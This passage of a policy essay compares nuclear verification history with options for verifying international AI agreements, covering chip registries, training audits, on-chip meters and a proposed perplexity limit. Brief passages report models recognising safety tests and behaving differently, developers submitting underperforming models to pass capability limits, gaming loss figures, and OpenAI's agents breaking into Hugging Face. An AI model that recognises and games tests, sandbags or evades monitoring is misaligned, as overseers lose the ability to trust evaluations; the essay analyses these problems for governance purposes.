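Verification clearly replaced some of the trust that the superpowers lacked. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, an American inspector at Votkinsk in 1988 told a reporter, "Everything is suspect," and thought the Soviets had to prove otherwise. It is harder to test the claim that cooperating on verification then made the two governments trust each other.

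The strongest case for monitoring inside a country's borders may be an experiment that began in 1986, during Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests. In May, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismographs near the main Soviet and American test sites. By July, American scientists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, in a region long closed to foreigners. The hard rock there carried seismic waves well, which suggested that stations inside the Soviet Union could detect much smaller explosions than stations abroad. The two governments had failed to agree on this kind of access between 1958 and 1963.

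But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during tests. The experiment showed that Soviet leaders would admit foreign scientists, but not that they would let them monitor a test. In 1988, the two governments each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions at the test site. Two years later, they agreed on monitoring rules that allowed two unratified treaties from the 1970s, which limited the size of underground explosions, to enter into force.

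The scientists probably made those steps easier by showing that the practical problems were manageable. It is less clear that they changed what either government wanted, since Gorbachev was already looking for agreements and had proposed tighter verification himself.

In *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, Lifflander (2012) recalls that former enemies who worked at the gates formed working relationships and friendships. Inspections continued without interruption through the failed Soviet coup of August 1991 and the months that followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Familiar routines may have helped, but both governments also still wanted the treaty.

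Personal trust between inspectors did not protect the agreements once relations between the governments worsened. By 2020, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for most of three decades. Russia still violated the INF Treaty and later suspended New START.

### After New START

New START, which entered into force in 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status.

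The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia formally suspended both inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither country had inspected the other's nuclear bases under it for almost six years.

American officials reported that Russia stayed below the limits until the treaty ended, according to *After New START* (2026). The State Department was less certain about warheads. In its report on 2024, it was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. Satellites can show launchers, but without inspections nobody could look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads.

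Russia had offered to voluntarily keep to the treaty's terms for another year. When the treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted reports of a possible informal arrangement, with no mention of verification. RFE/RL reported that the American position was that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. By August, according to Kommersant, the United States had declined to hold talks on Russia's offer.

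Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable. As of early December, neither the United States nor Russia has a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces. Each has to count the other's forces mainly from space, as it did in 1972, but there is now no agreed limit to compare the count with.

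## What can be checked in AI development

Satellites could count Soviet missile silos because a silo is large, takes months to build and has only one purpose. AI data centres are also large and slow to build, but the same building can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. An AI agreement therefore has to specify what it limits, and that choice determines what evidence a violator would leave. The agreement could cover the chips a party owns, a training run, a model's capabilities, the result of a safety test or the uses of a model.

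### The evidence for each kind of promise

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check because they are physical objects with sales records, shipping papers and electricity bills. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It knows much less about where the chips are, having identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. A violator could escape notice by spreading chips among small ones.

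A training run, the calculation that produces a model, often lasts months. It uses a lot of electricity, creates heavy traffic between chips and appears in the accounts of any cloud company that rents out the chips. But a developer could divide the run among several cloud companies or describe it as something else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own computing figures.

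Capability is closer to what worries governments, but testers need access to the model, and tests become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, once a standard test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Scores then stopped rising, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Developers normally want high scores, but under a limit on capability they would want low ones, and they could submit a version of the model that performs below its real ability.

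A safety test records how a model behaved on one occasion, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests had some value for comparing models, but they are a poor basis for promising that a model will never do something.

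Whether inspectors can check promises about how a model is used depends on who runs it. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs and show them to an inspector. Anyone with a separate copy can delete the logs, and armed forces would run their copies on secret networks. Inspectors might learn of a violation only from its effects, as with the hospital in Chengdu.

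### Registries, inspections and training records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a party has accurately described the computing it declares, and that it is doing no large-scale computing that it hasn't declared, whether at known data centres or hidden ones.

A chip registry would help find undeclared computing by recording each new chip at the factory, tracking it to a data centre and logging every later transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten think a registry is technically feasible because so few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

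A registry cannot trace chips sold before it began. Inspectors would have to find those chips separately, and each year of delay adds more of them. This is a reason to act early even if governments would be no more stubborn later.

At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering. To find undeclared sites, governments would use satellites, power records, intelligence and informants. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

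Checking a declared training run is more like an audit. The developer would keep the code, a record of the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors could choose one interval, repeat that part of the training on computers both sides trust and see whether they get the same result. They would also have to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If sensor readings suggest that a site with 10,000 chips used 90 per cent of its capacity, but the declared jobs would have used only 70 per cent, the equivalent of 2,000 chips is unaccounted for.

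Devices outside the chips could supply the measurements. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and simpler sensors would measure power use, but each side might suspect the other of rigging the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust. The records would be evidence of how the chips were used. Inspectors would still have to decide whether that use was allowed, and the method does not address hidden sites.

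Cloud companies already record much of what a cooperative check would need, including the number and type of chips each customer uses. Software can also estimate what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

Even a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms if AI training was rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of both the training jobs and the others. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flag in six would be correct. That is good enough for choosing which jobs to look at more closely, but not for accusing anyone.

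People are another source of evidence. Whistleblowers can report violations, inspectors can interview staff, and intelligence agencies can recruit sources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent assessors inside AI companies with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These methods need little new technology, but a government could give forbidden work to a small group of loyal staff, and outsiders cannot easily measure how many violations go unreported.

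### Meters inside the chips

The most ambitious proposals would build the checks into the chips. In one design, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks and has a limited allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which together would use up to about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

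Another design puts one supervising processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data. This processor would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeated it would defeat the whole system. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. Nvidia intended these for finding faults, and software can access them, so they are a weak defence against an owner who wants to cheat.

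Ansari thinks the standard for chips should be that tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals the IAEA puts on nuclear stores. A chip that nobody could open is probably impossible to make, but a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate.

The table combines Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware methods with the assessment by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
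|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Exists |
| Power measurement | That a site is doing heavy computing of some kind | Exists |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Could start soon; effectiveness unknown |
| Software that recognises AI training | What kind of work the chips are doing | Prototypes work with cooperative users |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | Needs engineering and coordination |
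| Network taps and outside sensors | Whether declared work explains all activity | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a declared run produced a particular model | Among the least mature |

The methods that work now depend on cooperation, which makes them more useful to a government regulating its own companies than to rivals checking each other. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features in chips, network taps, outside sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. As with repeated inspections, extra layers help less when one cause can defeat several of them, and a government that controls the data centre and its staff could defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible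 to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Baker's case for preparation

Two years before that study, its lead author compared the task with nuclear verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The paper argues that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed. It covers training that uses thousands of specialised chips and addresses three obstacles.

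One obstacle is secrecy, which also limited what inspectors could see at Votkinsk. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even disclosed missile bases. If engineers develop ways to check chips without reading the data on them, the remaining worry is having inspectors nearby, which states have accepted before. Another obstacle is cost. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would directly cost no more than what states accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that the rules cover only large-scale computing. The last obstacle is the lack of legal powers and precedents. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand, because each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one.

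Baker found that the strongest verification system in each category of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, and that these systems detected the few serious violations that came to light. This record is encouraging but limited, because there were few attempted violations and any undiscovered ones would be missing from it.

Later research supports part of the argument. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. The Seoul paper is a small piece of the preparation that Baker called for, most of which has not happened. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A project that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not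 stay so concentrated for that long.

Koopmanschap and Barten raise a more serious difficulty. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and asked which part would fail first as dangerous models needed fewer chips. Monitoring known data centres and tracking new chips would still work in principle, but finding hidden sites would not, and the proposals pay less attention to that problem. Their analysis leaves out political and legal obstacles and assumes states would accept shutting down a data centre as a last resort, so even the parts they call feasible may be hard to achieve. Baker noted in 2023 that a threshold might have to change as training became more efficient. If it changes quickly, the comparison with nuclear verification becomes less reassuring, because what nuclear inspectors had to look for did not shrink every year.

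### The same model with fewer chips

Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

Suppose that each year better methods cut the computation needed to reach the same capability to a sixth of what it was the year before. The power figures assume about one kilowatt per chip.

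| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Chips for a 90-day run | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Power | 32 megawatts | 5.4 megawatts | 0.9 megawatts |

If a treaty requires inspection of every run above 10^26 operations, a developer can train an equally capable model a year later with a sixth as many operations and never report it. After about eight months, the site needed for such a run would already draw less than 10 megawatts, the level above which satellites can reliably detect it. A violator could also start the original run immediately on 10,000 chips and finish in about 290 days, though a longer run gives others more time to notice.

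Small accounting errors also become more important. A 1 per cent error at a site with 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, which two years from now would be enough to train the model. If 100,000 chips worldwide had no known owner, they could support three such training runs at once today and more than 100 by then.

The sixfold rate is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates the effect of better methods by comparing models' capabilities with the computation used to train them, then using statistics to separate out the gains from larger training runs. This estimate is less certain than a count of chips. But a slower rate would only delay the problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the developer would need about 10,700 chips after one year and 3,600 after two.

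Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, but the rules would then apply to more and more universities and ordinary companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Or they could leave the threshold unchanged and accept that models once at the frontier will spread. That may be tolerable where defenders have better models by then, as in some kinds of cybersecurity. It is less tolerable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that model does not become harmless when a better one appears.

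The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and one recommendation that Ansari cites would raise this threshold to 10^26. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The higher threshold would therefore already exempt most of a leading developer's recent models from the extra duties.

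### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring the model itself. Before a model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. For each position in a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower value means better predictions. For example, the loss is 0.92 if p is always 0.4 and 0.69 if p is always 0.5.

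In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a private collection of the company's code. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor models well enough, for example because they have found a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

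A limit on perplexity would not become obsolete in the same way as a limit of 10^26 operations. A developer who finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model needs fewer chips, but a better model still has a lower perplexity.

But it could arrive quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the recent rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Some of the acceleration may come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test data.

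Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the measure on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report, gives the figures:

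| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests were run under different settings, so small differences in score mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain that way. Pachocki had also conceded that perplexity does not capture gains from written reasoning.

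Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that they could adjust the training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. An auditor who saw only the final loss could not detect this.

The remaining objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Its larger pretrained models also did better on automated tests for misbehaviour, where a lower score is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan adds that these results are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

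Developers are also hard to compare because each tests its models on different text and divides words into pieces differently, so a loss of 0.8 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.8 at another. Microsoft avoided this problem by running its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and dividing words the same way. The model's loss was 0.819, according to Mowshowitz. Companies that cooperate can therefore make comparisons, but American and Chinese developers would have to agree on a test set, and on someone to run it on models that neither side wants to hand over.

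Kaplan would instead track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that auditors inside the companies would verify the results. Using several measures is harder to game than using a single number, but it relies on capability and safety tests that can become too easy for models or that models can recognise as tests.

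Kaplan also observes that a low loss indicates a minimum level of capability but not a maximum. That suggests a narrower use for perplexity. An unusually low figure would be a good reason to examine a model before its developer went further, but a high one should not exempt a model.

### Chips compared with uranium

Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in that they pass through a handful of factories, whereas uranium mines proved too numerous for one agency to own. Chips are also easier to count than the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because each is a single object that can carry a serial number.

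In other respects chips are harder to control. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and a swab from a wall can reveal that someone enriched uranium there months earlier. A chip keeps no trace of a calculation once its memory has been cleared, so the only evidence would be a record from a meter or a network tap. Converting low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes at least three months, while a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model within hours. The training run then takes up most of the breakout time, and better training methods can shorten it.

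The largest difference from nuclear inspection is that AI has no known equivalent to the minimum amount of material a bomb needs. Physics sets that minimum, so the IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium. A hidden stock of chips can also train more capable models every year without growing, whereas a hidden stock of plutonium makes about the same number of bombs from one year to the next.

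### Copied models and stolen bomb designs

Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was closely based on it. The theft saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and assemble a weapon, which took until 1949. Under a safeguards system, inspectors would have had several opportunities to notice this work.

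A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals a copy of them has the finished model. The thief can start running it immediately, with far fewer chips than the developer used to train it. A chip registry might still limit how many copies the thief could run, because serving millions of users takes a great deal of computing. It would do little against someone who needed only a few copies to attack a power grid.

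Verification is weakest for model weights. Inspectors can check who has access to the weights, how the developer protects them and whether large files have left the building, but they cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Once a developer publishes the weights, as many Chinese companies do, no one can restrict access to them. A promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities is therefore much more useful if the developer must run the tests before releasing the weights, while inspectors can still act on the results.

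## Giving an international body authority

A safety test can prevent a dangerous release only if someone has the right to see the result and someone has the power to act on it. Governments often grant one but refuse the other. An international governance body may hold any of five powers, and each requires something different from its members.

| Power | What a member accepts | A body that has it |
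|---|---|---|
| Convene | Its officials attend meetings and hear complaints | UN General Assembly |
| Advise | Independent experts publish findings it may dislike | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Set standards | Other countries help write rules for its industry | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Inspect | Foreign officials enter its sites and read its records | IAEA |
| Sanction | Others may punish it against its will | UN Security Council |

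If an international body only holds meetings, a government can walk out. If the body gives advice, the government may be embarrassed but still makes its own decisions. Once the body sets standards, other countries influence the government's domestic rules, though it can still judge for itself whether it meets them. Inspection takes that judgement away, and inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets even from a state that obeys every rule. Sanctions do not harm an honest state as long as it trusts the people who decide on them, but rival states rarely have that trust.

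A government that agrees to give an international body one power does not commit itself to giving it another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has advised governments since 1988, but they have never let it set an emissions limit. Over forty years, the IAEA gained much more power to inspect but hardly any more power to punish.

### From Atoms for Peace to the IAEA

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new agency. The agency would store the material and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower said the plan had the advantage that it could start with small contributions, before countries had agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

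The larger aim was disarmament. In *Looking back*, an essay for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer explains that the contributions were meant to shrink American and Soviet stocks until neither country could deliver a surprise knockout blow. In time the agency would also monitor a freeze on new production. This was the most important of four tasks Eisenhower had in mind, but by 1957 none of the four was likely soon.

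The Soviet government at first refused to discuss the agency unless the powers also renounced the use of nuclear weapons. Molotov warned the Americans in 1954 that power reactors would give many countries material for bombs. The United States went ahead with its allies and the main uranium producers, and the Soviets joined the talks in 1955, probably because staying out would have left the Americans to distribute the technology alone. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected that controls would apply to poor countries that needed help but not to rich ones.

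The negotiators settled these disputes by making inspection a condition of assistance. The IAEA could inspect only material and equipment that it had supplied or that a state had asked it to cover. A member that asked for neither assistance nor coverage would not be inspected. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that all 82 participants at the conference on the agency's statute supported the text, and that 70 states signed it on 26 October 1956.

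### The first inspections

The IAEA began work in 1957 with little to inspect. The United States was already supplying reactors and fuel directly to dozens of countries and checking for itself how they were used, so few governments needed the agency as a supplier. One exception was Japan, which obtained three tonnes of uranium through the IAEA in 1959 for a research reactor and accepted safeguards in return. The agency's first general rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. Its first inspection, in 1962, was of a small research reactor in Norway.

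The IAEA's inspection work grew because the United States handed over its own inspections to the agency. From the early 1960s, it asked its customers to let the IAEA check American-supplied equipment. Many customers preferred this because they were members of the IAEA but had no say over American inspectors. In 1964 the United States also opened a commercial power station in Massachusetts to the agency, partly to show other countries that inspection would not disrupt a business. The Soviet Union had opposed safeguards but began to support them around this time, as it grew more worried about a West German bomb.

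These inspections covered particular items, so a country could have one reactor under safeguards and another that nobody checked. Canada gave India a research reactor as aid, under a 1956 agreement that included a promise of peaceful use but no inspections. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

### Inspecting a whole country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap for states that joined without nuclear weapons. They had to accept what International Information Programs calls comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material and activities. The IAEA's power to apply these safeguards came from a treaty that the superpowers wanted, because the agency could not have claimed it for itself. Other states accepted this power as part of the bargain.

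States still negotiated hard over what inspectors could do. Diplomats in Vienna wrote the model agreement in less than a year, in 1970 and 1971. West Germany and Japan worried about industrial secrets, so the agreement limited routine visits to agreed points in each plant. Euratom, Western Europe's own nuclear organisation, kept its inspectors and shared the work with the IAEA. These concessions brought major industrial states into the system, but they also produced the habit of checking only what a state had declared, which Iraq later exploited.

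The five recognised nuclear states did not have to accept inspections. They could volunteer civilian plants for inspection, and all five eventually did, but the IAEA has never had the right to verify how much bomb material they make. An AI body with the same exemption would inspect almost every country except the United States and China.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved wider inspections in two steps. In 1995 it accepted measures that existing agreements already allowed. Measures that needed new legal authority went into the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state could accept or refuse. The protocol lets inspectors visit some sites at 24 hours' notice, but the host may shield sensitive equipment. States could also expect fewer routine inspections once the IAEA was satisfied that they had no hidden material. More than 140 states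 have brought a protocol into force, but some states, including Brazil and Egypt, had not signed one by 2025.

In each case, states accepted more inspection because of something outside the agency: the chance to buy a reactor, a treaty backed by both superpowers, or the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The agency contributed trained staff and working procedures. The negotiators of the 1968 treaty could assign inspections to an organisation that had already been doing them on a smaller scale for six years.

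Members also widened the IAEA's powers by signing separate agreements with it rather than amending its statute. Amending the statute has proved much harder. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board still lacked enough ratifications 25 years later.

### Iran and the limits of enforcement

If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can demand a remedy, cut off technical aid, suspend the state's privileges as a member and report the matter to the UN Security Council. Governments decide whether to take stronger action. In 2007 the Board suspended more than 20 aid projects in Iran, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

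The Board had reported Iran to the Security Council the year before. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts how the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The sanctions helped bring about a 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted very intrusive monitoring, but the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped observing it. The Council's five permanent members had wanted roughly the same thing in 2006 but no longer did when the next dispute came.

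On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran suspended cooperation, but by November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, IAEA (2025) reported. A new war began in February 2026. On 10 September Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that inspectors had not reached any declared facility since June. Their statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), adds that the IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but had not visited any other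 facility by mid-November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. No country has a veto on the Board, but Russia and China each have one on the Council, so the Council is unlikely to act. Baruch attacked the veto in 1946, and it still protects a violator with an ally that holds it.

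The Board had also waited 15 months after its finding. The four Western governments describe the delay as patience and the referral as a step the statute required.

Iran's case is only partly a failure of inspection. The IAEA found the unexplained traces, investigated them for years and told its members. Roberts (2012) argued in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work if Nuclear Power Grows* that giving inspectors more money and better technology would not help unless countries decided what to do after a violation. By 2025 the members disagreed about how to respond, and two governments used force.

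Bombing damaged Iran's nuclear sites, but it also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge about them. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors now cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to bomb grade, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

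Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. The accusation is self-serving, but military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Other governments can conclude, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts, that inspection becomes dangerous when it reveals targets to an enemy. A government asked to reveal its AI data centres would have the same worry, particularly if its rivals talked openly about sabotage.

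### What each AI proposal would allow

| Proposal | Convene | Advise | Set standards | Inspect | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution in the September 2026 call | Yes, when models cross capability thresholds | Not mentioned | Yes | Unclear | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Guterres's risk framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably voluntary | Unclear | No |
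| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By referral to others |
| Joint laboratory | No | Through its research | For its own work | Only if it has a monopoly | Only if it has a monopoly |
| Overlapping smaller bodies | Yes | Some | Yes | Possibly | Loss of sales or supplies |

The appeal led by Norway and Finland is weaker than some press accounts suggest. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The text that Finland's president published does not call the standards binding, and its phrase "enable verification" might mean employing inspectors or only agreeing on methods for others to use. The text also contains no mention of penalties and no request for developers to slow down.

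The appeal's 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because the president and the prime minister of Finland both signed. Several newspapers counted the signatures as 22 countries.

The two organisers have also left the form of the institution open. President Stubb prefers something like the IAEA within the UN but does not want people to reject the idea because of the UN label, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Prime Minister Støre thinks the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, are more focused.

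The UN already has one body that advises on AI and another that convenes talks about it. The advisory body is a scientific panel of 40 experts, and Guterres says in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* that their work is supposed to serve as an early warning system. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel has no right to demand records from a company, so it depends on what developers and other investigators release. Despite the panel's limited powers, the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

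The Global Dialogue has the widest membership and the least power. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue's July meeting had never taken part in discussions of AI governance before.

Guterres went further on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. He asked governments to develop a framework within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. It would include coordinated testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit was meant to produce principles and methods that countries could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules. Governments might agree on those principles and methods in a year. Judging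 by the nuclear record, a right to enter laboratories would take longer. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

In September 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for an international agreement on AI "red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, they wanted an independent body to oversee the agreement but left the details to governments. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

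At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, company leaders asked for more than many governments have offered. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and a system for reporting incidents quickly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Neither leader's proposals, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), would give an international body power to punish.

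The American government rejected the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He had said much the same at the UN a year earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Kratsios wanted each government to build its own expertise and share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, and China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. But Fu did not offer to open Chinese developers to foreign inspectors, and Beijing risks little by supporting the UN while Washington is blocking anything stronger.

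### An inspectorate or a laboratory

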